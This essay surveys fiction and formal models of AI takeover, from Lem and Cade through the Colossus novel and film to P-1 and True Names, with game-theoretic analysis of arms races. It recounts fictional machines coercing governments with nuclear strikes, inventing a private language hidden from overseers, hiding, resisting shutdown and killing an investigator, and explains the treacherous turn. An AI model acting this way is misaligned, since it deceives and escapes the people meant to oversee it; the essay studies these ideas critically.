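Lem's *The Investigation*, published in Poland in 1959, is a detective story set in England. Corpses seem to get up and walk away, and a police lieutenant named Gregory has to find out who is responsible. *Bayesian realism* (2021), an essay on the novel, notes that a miracle would explain everything neatly, but that Lem could hardly consider one for long in a book published in a communist state. The passage on the arms race is a digression from this plot, in which one character explains to another where the competition between the great powers must lead.

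Once the two sides start to escalate, he says, each has to keep improving its weapons. Eventually the weapons cannot get any better, and the only thing left to improve is the brain that gives the orders. Since nobody can perfect the human brain, the next stage is an automated headquarters with electronic strategy machines.

He then asks whether these machines have a natural size, and answers with an example from chess. A computer that sees ten moves ahead will always beat one that sees eight or nine, and seeing further takes a bigger machine, so neither side can stop enlarging its own while the other continues.

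A bigger strategy machine also needs more information to plan a war well, including information about factories, budgets and supplies. Its plans then start to determine what happens in those areas. "Once you create this kind of brain you have to listen to it," says Lem's speaker, who predicts that it will decide where to put the button that starts the war, whether to change the infantry's uniforms and how much of a certain steel the country should make. It will also ask for money for all this.

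His reason is competition with the rival power. If a parliament debates whether to grant the machine's request, he says, the other side may pull ahead, so after a while the country has to do without parliamentary decisions. Humans lose control as the machine's knowledge grows. He predicts that there will be two of these brains, one on each side of the ocean, and that each will demand to be made bigger before it takes its next step. His listener compares the result to a chessboard on which two mechanical players move everyone else about forever.

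Both machines in Lem's argument do the jobs they were built for. Neither rebels, misreads its orders or has goals of its own. People never vote for machine rule, but they approve one request after another because each refusal would help the enemy. Butler's Erewhonians could destroy their machines because no neighbour threatened them. Lem explained why a country with a rival might be unable to do the same, even if everyone in it wanted to.

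Some steps in the argument are less certain than the speaker admits. A chess program that looks one move further ahead usually wins, but not always, and both players can see the whole board. In war each side hides most of its forces, and a machine cannot calculate its way around information it lacks. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because governments would enlarge their machines if they merely believed that the extra foresight might decide a war.

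The step from advice to authority is harder to defend. A government could take a machine's advice on radar and supply and still keep the important decisions, as the Air Force did with SAGE. The superpowers also began limiting their competition by treaty in 1972. However, something like Lem's point that parliaments would be too slow to keep such decisions did come true, although the power went to one person instead of a strategy machine. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without asking Congress, largely because a debate would take longer than a missile's flight.

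### The same argument as a forecast

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes a very similar argument from a non-fiction work cited only as "Cade (1966)". This is almost certainly *Other Worlds Than Ours* (1966), a British book by C. Maxwell Cade about possible life on other planets. *AGI Quotes*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, includes other passages from pages 220 to 228 of Cade, one of them about contact with a superior community. The bibliography begins on page 229, according to the library record of the 1967 American edition, so the forecast would come from the book's closing pages.

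Cade argues that a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort to build, so a nation that built one would want its money's worth and would use it for major decisions of national policy. The nation would then face what he calls an "awful dilemma". Limiting the data that the machine receives would make its advice worse, but not limiting it would in effect hand the country over to the machine's judgement.

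This is a partial answer to anyone who hopes to keep the machine only as an adviser. A machine can have complete information about a country and still have no power to give orders. But a government that cannot check the machine's advice, and has seen it turn out well many times, will find it difficult to overrule, particularly in a crisis.

Cade thinks that a country led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the world, and that this alone guarantees somebody will try to build one. If the West does not, others will, in places "where people are more accustomed to iron dictatorships". In his scenario, every major nation will have to choose between surrendering control to "mechanical ministers" and being dominated by nations that already have. The process ends with a single supreme authority over the Earth. Muehlhauser points out that this anticipates what Bostrom later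 called a singleton, a single world decision-maker with no effective rival.

Lem's speaker expects a permanent contest between two machines, while Cade expects one winner. Lem's own chess comparison supports Cade. If the player who sees ten moves ahead always beats the player who sees nine, one side will eventually get a move ahead and win. A lasting stalemate requires either that small leads do not matter much or that the loser can still destroy the winner, as was roughly the case with nuclear weapons.

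*The Investigation* did not appear in English until 1974, so Cade probably arrived at the argument without Lem's help. Cade published it in the same year as *Colossus*, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later gave competition a similar role in his warnings. These writers were all living through the same arms race and may have extrapolated from it in the same way, so their separate agreement does not make the conclusion right.

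Cade also wrote that a superintelligent machine might show the society that had served it no more consideration than a brewer shows to yeast. But he did not account for this danger when predicting what governments would do, so he left open whether a country would still hand over command to a machine it knew might turn on it.

### A small game with two countries

A game between two countries partly explains the race that Lem and Cade describe. Each country either keeps its military strategy under human command or hands it over to a machine. If both keep human command, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one hands over its strategy, it gains the upper hand and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and the world is more dangerous for both. The numbers are invented, but they rank the outcomes as Lem and Cade assume.

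Now suppose that each machine in command has a probability *q* of seizing control for itself, independently of the other. If either does so, everyone gets 0, including a country that never handed anything over. A country can then expect the following on average:

| | The rival keeps human command | The rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| The country keeps human command | 3 | 1 × (1 − *q*) |
| The country hands over | 4 × (1 − *q*) | 2 × (1 − *q*)² |

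If the rival keeps human command, handing over is better when 4(1 − *q*) is more than 3, so *q* must be below 1/4. If the rival hands over, handing over too is better when 2(1 − *q*)² is more than 1 − *q*, so *q* must be below 1/2.

When *q* is below 1/4, then, a country does better by handing over, whatever its rival does. At *q* = 0.2, both hand over and each can expect 1.28, compared with 3 if both had stayed as they were. The chance that at least one machine seizes control is 36 per cent. Both governments may hand over even if they are sensible and understand the danger, because a country that holds back alone expects only 0.8. It falls behind and still runs the risk from its rival's machine.

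When *q* is between 1/4 and 1/2, there are two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither country gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both countries keep human command, and in the other, both hand over. What a country should do depends on what it expects of its rival. At *q* = 0.3, it should hand over if it thinks the chance that its rival will is more than about 42 per cent. At *q* = 0.4, the threshold rises to about 83 per cent. Inspectors who could show each country that the other's generals were still in charge would therefore help a great deal in this range. Below 1/4, inspectors alone would achieve little, because each country would want to hand over even if it were sure that the other had not.

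If the machine's danger is above 1/2, a country is better off keeping humans in command, whether or not its rival has such a machine. Lem and Cade's argument therefore fails above that level.

The game supports Lem and Cade only if governments believe the risk to be fairly small. Their decisions depend on their estimates of the risk, so if the real *q* is 0.6 but both governments estimate 0.2, both will hand over, and the chance of a takeover is 84 per cent. Their decisions also depend on the payoffs. If the upper hand is worth 3.3 rather than 4, a country gains by moving first only when *q* is below about 9 per cent. If being dominated is worth 0.2 rather than 1, a country will follow its rival at any risk below 90 per cent. Cade's "iron dictatorships" lower the value of being dominated in this way, since the worse life under the enemy seems, the more risk a country will accept to avoid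 it.

Independence is a convenient assumption, but it may well be false. Two countries might build their machines in such similar ways that either both machines seize control or neither does. In that case, once its rival has handed over command, a country adds no further danger by doing the same. It gets 2(1 − *q*) by following and 1 − *q* by holding back, so following is now better at any risk short of certainty. Both countries keeping human command is still an equilibrium when *q* is above 1/4.

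The same three ranges appear in a game about companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies race to develop AI safely or unsafely, and a company that always chooses the unsafe way loses everything with a fixed probability. If companies can only be always safe or always unsafe, both are unsafe when that probability is below about 51 per cent. Both outcomes are stable between 51 and 92 per cent, and only safe development is stable above that. The ranges are higher than in the game of the two countries because the prize for winning is very large compared with what a company earns along the way. As *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains for a game of this kind, a company that takes the risk endangers only its own payoff. In the game of the two countries, by contrast, a country that kept its generals in command would still be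 in danger from its rival's machine.

### Racing to the precipice

Besides choosing between full human command of a machine and none, countries can choose how carefully to build it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice of how much care to take for any number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team in their model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers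 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* equal teams. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that number exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. Teams therefore take more care if capability counts for more (higher μ), if they hate each other less (lower *e*) and if there are fewer of them (lower *n*).

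If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. The second team could still overtake by being more reckless, so the leader cuts its safety *s* until overtaking is no longer worthwhile, at *s* = Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a smaller lead, it would accept a higher chance.

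The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that capability can affect the score twice as much as safety does:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

The main result, which surprised the three researchers, is that information increases the danger. Teams that know nothing are always the safest, because none of them can find out that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. The rest of the pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know everything than for each to know only about itself. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters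 a lot, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

This result concerns a different kind of information from the advice to send inspectors, which it seems to contradict. In the game of the two countries, it helps each to know that the other has kept its generals in command, while in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it hurts each team to know how capable the others are. But an inspector could hardly check who is in command without learning something about capability. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy about capability may prevent the trust that any agreement needs. They have more confidence in reducing enmity, for example through joint projects, which would also reduce the number of teams.

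In both models the players choose once, whereas Lem's two brains grow step by step while each side watches the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to Lem's scenario, with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances. In one equilibrium both firms race without end. In another, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what is known to be safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Both equilibria exist at intermediate levels of danger. Faster safety research favours the one with pauses, but the racing equilibrium still exists even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can.

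Even in the more careful equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, because it has the least to lose from speed and cannot get ahead by waiting. The UN command in Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" is in the same position when it is close to defeat and releases the robot weapons called claws.

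## What happens when two defence computers meet?

Lem expected two strategy machines to compete forever, and Cade expected one of them to win. In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, an American and a Soviet defence computer, each with authority over its country's weapons, instead discover each other and combine, and both countries lose. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps most of this plot but changes several details and the last line.

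### How two governments lose control

Charles Forbin has designed a computer called Colossus to control the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America. It is inside the Rocky Mountains, and once it starts, nobody can alter it or switch it off. In a speech quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1967), the President proudly tells the world that its defence is now "the responsibility of a machine".

Forbin tells the President about his doubts before Colossus starts. *The Colossus Trilogy* (Dellinger, 2019) recounts how a worried colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin answers that everyone else should have to read it. The government could have kept Colossus as an adviser or kept a veto over its launches. It does neither because a machine does not panic, and because an enemy cannot stop a launch by frightening, bribing or killing someone if no person's consent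 is needed. The President is also glad to be rid of the burden.

Herman Kahn's doomsday machine depended on the same idea, that a threat works best if nobody can withdraw it. But Kahn's machine had one simple task, whereas Colossus has to judge what counts as a threat and how to respond, and nobody can correct those judgements either.

Soon after it starts, Colossus reports that another such machine exists. In the film, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but did not know what it was. The Soviet Union then announces its own computer, Guardian. Forbin says in the film that Colossus may be "built better than we thought". That should worry everyone, but its makers can treat the surprise as a success because a defence computer is meant to find secret enemy weapons.

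Colossus next asks for a direct line to Guardian, and Guardian asks for one to Colossus. According to publisher Hachette Australia's summary, Forbin is alarmed that his computer can ask for anything at all. He agrees anyway, because the request seems to fit its mission. In the film, the President hopes the link will reveal what the Soviet machine can do. Both governments could have refused, or had someone read each message before passing it on, which would have slowed the exchange to a human pace and made it much less informative.

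The machines begin with elementary mathematics. They soon exchange scientific theories that no human knows, too fast for either country's experts to follow, and in the film they invent a language that no human can read. The two leaders realize they cannot tell whether military secrets are passing down the line, so they agree to cut it.

Both machines demand that the link be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. Only the computers can shoot the missiles down, and in the novel they will not do so until the link is back. The leaders restore it, because even if they accepted the loss of both targets, the machines could repeat the demand with their remaining missiles. In the film, both governments then lie about the attacks. The Americans announce that a missile went off course during a test, and the Soviets blame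 a meteorite for the destruction of a town. The public therefore has no chance to object while it might still make a difference.

Forbin and Kupri, who created Guardian, cannot switch the machines off, so they plan to have technicians secretly disable the warheads a few at a time during routine maintenance. By now Colossus watches Forbin constantly through cameras and microphones, and the machines order Kupri's death. Forbin persuades Colossus that humans need regular sex in private, so that a colleague, Cleo Markham, can pose as his lover and carry messages to the resistance. Forbin and his allies pretend to obey until they are strong enough to rebel, as people in other stories fear machines will do.

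The plan fails because Colossus has noticed the tampering. It announces to the world that it is in control and orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, whose inhabitants must leave. While he argues with it, he learns that a warhead has exploded in an American silo. Colossus set it off on purpose, and it then destroys Los Angeles as a punishment.

The leaders stand to lose more by refusing at each stage. Before Colossus started, a veto would have lost the government a little deterrence. At the link stage, refusing would have lost it some intelligence about Guardian. After the first launches, refusing means losing two targets, and by the end it means losing whole cities. Each time, the leaders compare the next demand with the loss they would suffer by refusing, and the demand looks smaller. They could have done better by asking what they would have to accept afterwards,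 though once the missiles are in the air they have only minutes to think.

### From the novel to the film

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
|---|---|---|
| First launches | The computers shoot down both missiles, but the explosions kill thousands | Colossus stops Guardian's missile, but its own destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town |
| Resistance | Technicians disable warheads during maintenance | The same plan, on a three-year timetable, and an attempt to overload Colossus with a doctored test program |
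| Punishment | Colossus explodes a warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles | Colossus has the programmers shot, then explodes one missile in each country |
| Site of the next computer | The Isle of Wight | Crete, from which 500,000 people must move |
| Last word | "Never?" | "Never!" |

The humans' hopes are dashed more cruelly in the film. Colossus orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control, which gives the technicians an excuse to open all of them quickly. They celebrate, and Colossus lets them go on, revealing what it knows only during a worldwide broadcast. In the broadcast it offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", as quoted in TCM's *The Forbin Project*.

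In both the novel and the film, Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and he answers "Never!" The film ends there, but Jones's novel adds one more word, "Never?"

He answered the question in two sequels. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, a sect worships the machine and treats Forbin as its apostle. Colossus runs cruel experiments to understand human feeling. In one of them, Dellinger reports, an artist dies trying to save the *Mona Lisa*. Forbin eventually helps to disable Colossus with instructions sent from Mars, then learns that it had been preparing to defend the Earth against the Martians. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) his allies switch it back on, and it protects humanity until people can protect themselves. The sequels soften the takeover by letting people regain their future for a while, although they need help from Mars to do so and soon need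 the machine again.

Few people saw the film when it came out. It cost about $2 million to make and took $308,828 at the cinemas tracked by the trade paper *Variety*. Universal first showed it without publicity in a single New York cinema, where it earned $7,473 in a week. In October 1970 it returned to New York on 37 screens and made about $150,000. Savino (2023) calls it a "hit movie" in *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel*, but by these figures it was a flop.

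*Colossus* did better with critics than at the box office. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* enjoyed its humour and intelligence, and it was nominated for the 1971 Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. A film can influence other writers and directors without a large audience, and this one reached more viewers on video from 1988. Still, its low ticket sales make it harder to argue that it taught the public to fear AI.

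### Does Colossus obey or rebel?

Critics disagree about what Colossus wants. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a machine that develops "ambitions of its own" and ignores all commands. It contrasts the "neurotic" HAL with an emotionless, arrogant Colossus. Cynthia C. Scott, writing in *Strange Horizons*, thinks Colossus pursues the aim its makers gave it, which was to prevent war. Because people start wars, it has to control them.

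Scott's reading fits the film's broadcast better, since Colossus says there that it has done what people built it to do. On this reading, *Colossus* is a clear case of perverse instantiation, because the computer's goal does not mention freedom and so it gives freedom no weight.

The novel fits less neatly. Its government builds Colossus to defend one country, but Colossus destroys Los Angeles with an enemy missile, which is hard to reconcile with that purpose. Colossus may have concluded that imposing permanent peace would protect more Americans than it killed, or its aims may have changed when it joined with Guardian. Jones never settles this, and he does not need to, because Forbin could not stop the machine in either case.

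### Why would rival machines combine?

The plot gives the machines a practical reason to merge, whether or not Jones planned it. Colossus has missiles aimed at the Soviet Union, so it can threaten the Soviet government but has much less power over the American one. Guardian has the opposite problem. If they cooperate, each can punish the other's makers. When the leaders cut the link, each machine fires at the other's country, and a Soviet missile later destroys Los Angeles. The arsenals had deterred the superpowers from attacking each other, and the machines in effect use them to make both governments obey.

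Combining also solves the problem each machine was built for. The main danger to either country is the other's missiles. A surprise attack might leave the other country enough of them to retaliate, but a partnership with the machine that controls them removes the danger without a war.

The machines' trust in each other is harder to explain. Either could lie over the link, and copying the other's data would help it prepare an attack. Jones has them start with mathematics, where each can check what the other sends, but a correct theorem is no evidence of what its sender intends to do with the missiles. Two machines can agree on every fact about the world and still have different aims, for example if one of them puts Soviet lives first, but Jones writes as though agreeing on facts would make them agree on aims.

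The possibility of a merger also changes the game between two countries that may each hand their strategy to a machine. In the earlier example, each machine had an independent 20 per cent chance of seizing control, which made the combined risk 36 per cent, and the second country gained by following the first. If the machines might combine, that risk could be much higher. With the same payoffs, a country that follows its rival gets 2 if neither machine seizes control, and one that holds back gets 1 with probability 0.8. Following stops being worthwhile once the combined risk exceeds 60 per cent. Only one country would then hand over command, and the other would accept being weaker.

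In *Colossus* this brake cannot work, because each government builds its machine in secret. When the Americans give up control, they do not know that another machine exists for Colossus to combine with. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams racing to build AI can become more reckless when they know about each other's capabilities. Jones's novel shows the opposite risk, that a government will do something irreversible because it does not know what its rival has already done.

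### AM and the extermination of humanity

The American writer Harlan Ellison took the merger further in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which the magazine *IF* printed in March 1967. In the story, the Cold War becomes a third world war between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The fighting is too complicated for people to manage, so each country builds an underground "Allied Mastercomputer", or AM, to coordinate its troops and weapons. The three machines grow until they honeycomb the planet. Then one of them becomes self-aware, absorbs the other two and kills everyone except five people.

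AM hates humanity. It keeps the five alive for 109 years to torture them, and it prevents them from killing themselves. While the group searches the caverns for canned food, the narrator, Ted, realises that they can still kill one another. He and Ellen kill the other three, and then he kills Ellen. AM is too slow to stop the killings and cannot revive the dead. It turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that can never harm itself.

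Ellison gives a reason for AM's hatred. The computer has a mind and enormous power, but its makers built it for war, and it cannot move about or create anything. In interviews, Ellison compared it to an unloved child and called the story a warning about the misuse of technology. A weapon might well be badly suited to anything but killing. But Ellison assumes that it would resent this as a person would, and the entire plot after the first massacre depends on that assumption.

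The merger gets much less explanation. The Soviet and Chinese machines are not consulted and do not resist, although governments at war would surely have tried to protect their computers from an enemy's. Readers learn about the merger when Gorrister, another prisoner, tells the history to a fellow captive as a kind of bedtime story. Ellison needs a godlike tormentor with no rival to whom the victims could appeal, and the merger creates one in a few lines. AM's name also plays on "I think, therefore I am", the first words that Hauser's Brain speaks to Lee.

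### A war between cities

The Japanese artist Osamu Tezuka had his machines fight instead. "Future", the second part of his manga *Phoenix*, was serialised in the magazine *COM* in 1967–68. The story is set in 3404, when civilisation is in decline, the surface is almost lifeless, and the remaining people live in five underground cities. They let giant computers govern them and treat the computers' decisions as final.

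Masato Yamanobe, a young official in the city of Yamato, lives with Tamami, a shapeshifting alien whose kind the city has ordered destroyed. He refuses to give her up, and they flee. The computers of Yamato and the rival city of Lengud disagree over what should happen to him. Neither gives way, and they start a nuclear war that destroys both cities. The other three cities also blow up, although they had no part in the dispute.

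If the people of both cities in Tezuka's story believe that their own computer cannot be wrong, no one can propose a compromise when the two computers disagree. The dispute is also about who has authority over a person, which calculation cannot settle. Colossus and Guardian cooperate because they begin with questions that have one right answer, unlike the question that Tezuka's computers begin with.

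The explosions in the three neutral cities have no such explanation. Tezuka needs everybody dead because *Phoenix* is about the rise and fall of life over immense periods. The Phoenix makes Masato immortal, and he waits through the ages for life to evolve again. Intelligent slugs eventually build a civilisation and destroy themselves in a war that involves no computers, so Tezuka treats the machines as one way among others for a civilisation to end.

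Together with Philip K. Dick's "The Defenders", these stories give four results for roughly the same situation. Dick's robots make peace and hide it, Jones's machines impose it by force, AM kills nearly everyone, and Tezuka's computers kill nearly everyone by fighting each other. The results depend on the goals the authors give the machines. Two machines have a reason to cooperate if both want to prevent war, but not if each wants its own decision to stand. Jones and Tezuka at least derive the outcome from such goals, though Jones skips the question of trust. None of the four authors shows why real defence computers would have one set of goals rather than another, so the stories do not help us judge which result is most likely.

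### Implausible or prescient?

*Colossus*, an essay about the film on a University of Southern California website, is the harshest of the critiques. It calls the film's warning so obvious and implausible that it is "disarmingly ineffectual". It objects that the plot requires both superpowers to have given up control of their missiles permanently, that the President is bizarrely complacent about this, and that hardly anyone voices a doubt. It also considers the technology far beyond anything that seemed near in 1970. The essay is not fully reliable on the plot, since it says Colossus destroys Guardian, when the two machines actually merge.

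The magazine writer Kulon takes nearly the opposite view in *Colossus* and counts the novel among the "more realistic and plausible" stories of AI takeover. Hill connects the film, in *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic '70s Thriller*, with a rule that people attribute to IBM training material from 1979. Under the rule, a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. Hill wonders whether science fiction like this inspired the rule's author but offers no evidence.

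In December 2026, CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* tied the film to current events. The article mentions a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and, in September, accused it and its competitor OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. It also picks out a shot, lasting only seconds, of a boy in the crowd waiting for Colossus to announce humanity's future. He wears a T-shirt with the machine's logo, which implies that people are already making and buying such shirts.

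Much of this disagreement is about different parts of the story. The essay is right that the first decision, to give a computer sole and permanent command of a country's nuclear weapons, is the hardest to believe. No government had done this in 1966. The complaint that nobody has doubts applies better to the film than to the novel, where Forbin warns the President beforehand and the President dismisses him. That is believable, because people who understand a machine often lack the authority to stop it.

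If the reader accepts the first decision, most of the rest follows. Governments under threat do make small concessions to avoid large losses, and they lie about accidents. The novel's technology also seems more plausible now than it did in 1970, when a computer that could surprise its designers and outpace the people monitoring it seemed remote.

The CrimeReads comparison is weaker on how control is lost. The researcher's accusation concerns companies that compete openly to improve their systems, whereas Jones's governments build two finished machines in secret and lose control because the machines command their missiles. A company could lose control of an AI system that had never been connected to a weapon, so keeping computers away from nuclear launches would not prevent it. The T-shirt is a better parallel, because Colossus has fans even before it finishes explaining its terms, although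 it rules by fear.

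## How did fiction picture a machine that nobody had put in charge seizing control?

Two governments gave Colossus and Guardian control of their countries' missiles from the start. Other writers imagined machines that began with no authority, such as a telephone network or a student's prank program. These writers had to explain how a machine could get power from people who never agreed to give it any.

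### A network that wakes up

In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), every telephone in the world rings at the same moment one night in 1975, just after satellites have linked the national telephone systems. Some British telephone engineers discuss the mystery the next day. One of them suggests that the new network has more switches than a brain has nerve cells and has begun to think, which would make the ringing a newborn's cry of pain.

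The engineers are half joking, but the news gets worse while they talk. The journalist John Markoff, quoted in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, compares the network to a baby that causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The engineers decide that somebody must shut down the satellites, but these no longer respond to commands from the ground.

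Clarke's network means no harm. It tries out whatever it is connected to, as a baby tries out its limbs, and by 1975 that includes missiles. The awakening is harder to believe, because Clarke assumes that enough linked switches will make a mind, whatever the links are for. The internet now joins far more switches than his telephone network did, and it has not become conscious. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, credits the story as an inspiration.

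### Brunner's tapeworm and the Xerox worm

In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), Nick Haflinger, on the run from a secret American training scheme for gifted children, writes and releases a "tapeworm", a program that copies itself from computer to computer and publishes the government's secrets. If the authorities destroy one segment, the others replace it, so they can remove the worm only by dismantling the whole network. It will also redirect money to people in need if the public approves in a vote. Haflinger uses the worm, which has no aims of its own, to seize control, and Brunner is on his side.

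*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes real programs at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that moved around a network of about a hundred computers, using those idle at night. Each program ran in segments on several machines, and when one machine dropped out, the remaining segments looked for another. The programs were named after a colleague pointed out their resemblance to Brunner's novel.

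The two researchers took little else from Brunner. They thought his tapeworm was "quite beyond our current capabilities". They traced some of their technical ideas to the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, where a program called Creeper had moved between machines before the novel appeared. Their worms displayed a cartoon of the day and made wake-up calls.

One morning, however, Shoch and Hupp found that dozens of computers had crashed, some of them in locked rooms. They had left a small worm running overnight, and a copy had probably become corrupted, so that it crashed every machine it reached and kept looking for more. They were reminded of Brunner's characters chasing a worm they cannot stop, but they had built in an emergency message that ordered every segment to halt. The message stopped the worm, leaving 100 crashed machines around the building. The worm had no way to detect or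 resist the emergency stop.

In 1981, the Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* used a story in which computer failures bring society to a halt to introduce newspaper readers to Xerox's worm. The article reported that the worm destroyed whatever programs a computer was running, but it entered only idle machines, where it displaced a routine memory test.

The word "virus" also came from fiction. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) traces the first published use of the word for something that infects computers to the stories that David Gerrold turned into *When HARLIE Was One* (1972). In a subplot, an unscrupulous scientist writes a program called VIRUS and plans to sell the cure, VACCINE. Noise on a telephone line then alters VIRUS, and the cure stops working.

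### The Adolescence of P-1

In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads like Brunner's also develops a mind. The program is written by Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1974, who reads a magazine article about teaching a set of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses and applies the idea to breaking into IBM mainframes. It tries to take over a computer's supervisor, the program that controls everything else on the machine. It records which attempts failed and adjusts the next one. When it succeeds, it passes itself and everything it has learned to any other computer it can reach by telephone line.

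The university notices and expels Burgess. He continues on rented computers and teaches the program to avoid detection. Kirkus Reviews (1977) notes that P-1 takes control of 114 systems on its first day. Burgess sends another program to destroy it before anyone can trace it to him. When P-1 stops responding, he concludes that it is gone. He could have warned the systems' operators, but only by confessing.

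P-1 has survived and now controls the machines that might have revealed it. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018) describes how it falsifies reports of computer use and hides its telephone bills inside the banks' systems. It reads Shakespeare on publishers' computers and rewrites its own clumsy code. It learns that a power failure or people could kill it. It also finds the name Gregory Burgess in the comments in its code.

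About three years after going silent, P-1 stops the mainframe at Burgess's workplace and prints "CALL GREGORY". It has taken over some 20,000 mainframes, nearly all of those in the United States, and can converse in English. It tells Burgess that his instructions to find more storage and avoid detection worked rather like hunger and fear, and that a mind grew out of them once it had enough memory. It also says it does not want to die.

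P-1 still needs people to build things. It pays Burgess to start a company and recruit Hundley, a scientist developing a memory unit large enough to hold all of P-1. It also wants to live in Pi Delta, a secret military computer centre that can run for long periods without outside supplies. A Navy investigator named Burke traces a break-in there to P-1 and threatens Burgess with prison. Burgess and Hundley persuade P-1 to work for the military as the centre's security monitor. P-1 studies the people around it and decides that Burke is dangerous, so it alters an air traffic controller's screen, and Burke's plane crashes.

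The military then attacks Pi Delta. It destroys the antennas P-1 is trying to escape through, and soldiers storm the building. P-1 has planted explosives but agrees to let the soldiers in to prevent further deaths. When they kill Burgess, P-1 blows up the centre. Months later his widow, Linda, types P-1's name at a terminal in Waterloo, and it answers in pig Latin, telling her to cool it.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* credits Ryan with an early version of what Bostrom later called the treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and acts against its makers once it is strong enough. A weak machine with hostile aims has reason to cooperate, because otherwise its makers will change it or switch it off. The makers therefore cannot tell from good behaviour in tests whether a machine is friendly, since a hostile one would behave the same way until they could no longer stop it.

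P-1 fits this description only in part. During its three years of silence it hides and does nothing to win anyone's trust, and when it returns it is friendly to its maker, Burgess. This first silence may not have been a deliberate trick, since Burgess had built the program to escape notice, and he too failed to notice it. P-1's time at Pi Delta is a closer match, because the military accepts it as a guard and it uses its access to other computers to kill the man who found it.

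According to the same timeline, P-1 develops the aims of preserving itself and acquiring resources, which would help a machine achieve almost any goal. This is slightly generous to Ryan, because Burgess himself puts early versions of both aims into the program, and P-1 then works out how much they require. SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) describes P-1 as a curious boy who grows into a murderous man, but its aims change less than its abilities do. With 114 computers it can avoid detection by going quiet, and once it has the air traffic control system it can also kill the detective.

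In BYTE's *Artificial Intelligence* issue of September 1981, Donald Byrd objected that the mainframes of the 1970s could never have supported a mind like P-1, the program in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*. He suggested that Ryan should have set the book in the 1990s. Memory turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed, since small language models that converse fluently now fit into P-1's 5,800 megabytes. P-1's ability to learn was harder to achieve. In November 1988 a real worm spread to thousands of computers on the internet by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common programs. Spafford reports that programmers at Berkeley had the first countermeasures within twelve hours of its discovery. Unlike P-1, the worm could not invent new methods in response.

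### Machines that recruit people

Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), for which Marvin Minsky later wrote an afterword, is about another program that somebody should have switched off, known as the Mailman. It recruits hackers by promising them power and claims to have caused a revolution in Venezuela. The US government forces a hacker, Roger Pollack, to investigate. Because the Mailman communicates only in writing and answers slowly, Pollack and his ally Erythrina begin to suspect that it is an invader from space. They gain access to much of the world's computing power and defeat it, but both sides use military weapons in the fight, and the damage to computer systems causes a worldwide depression.

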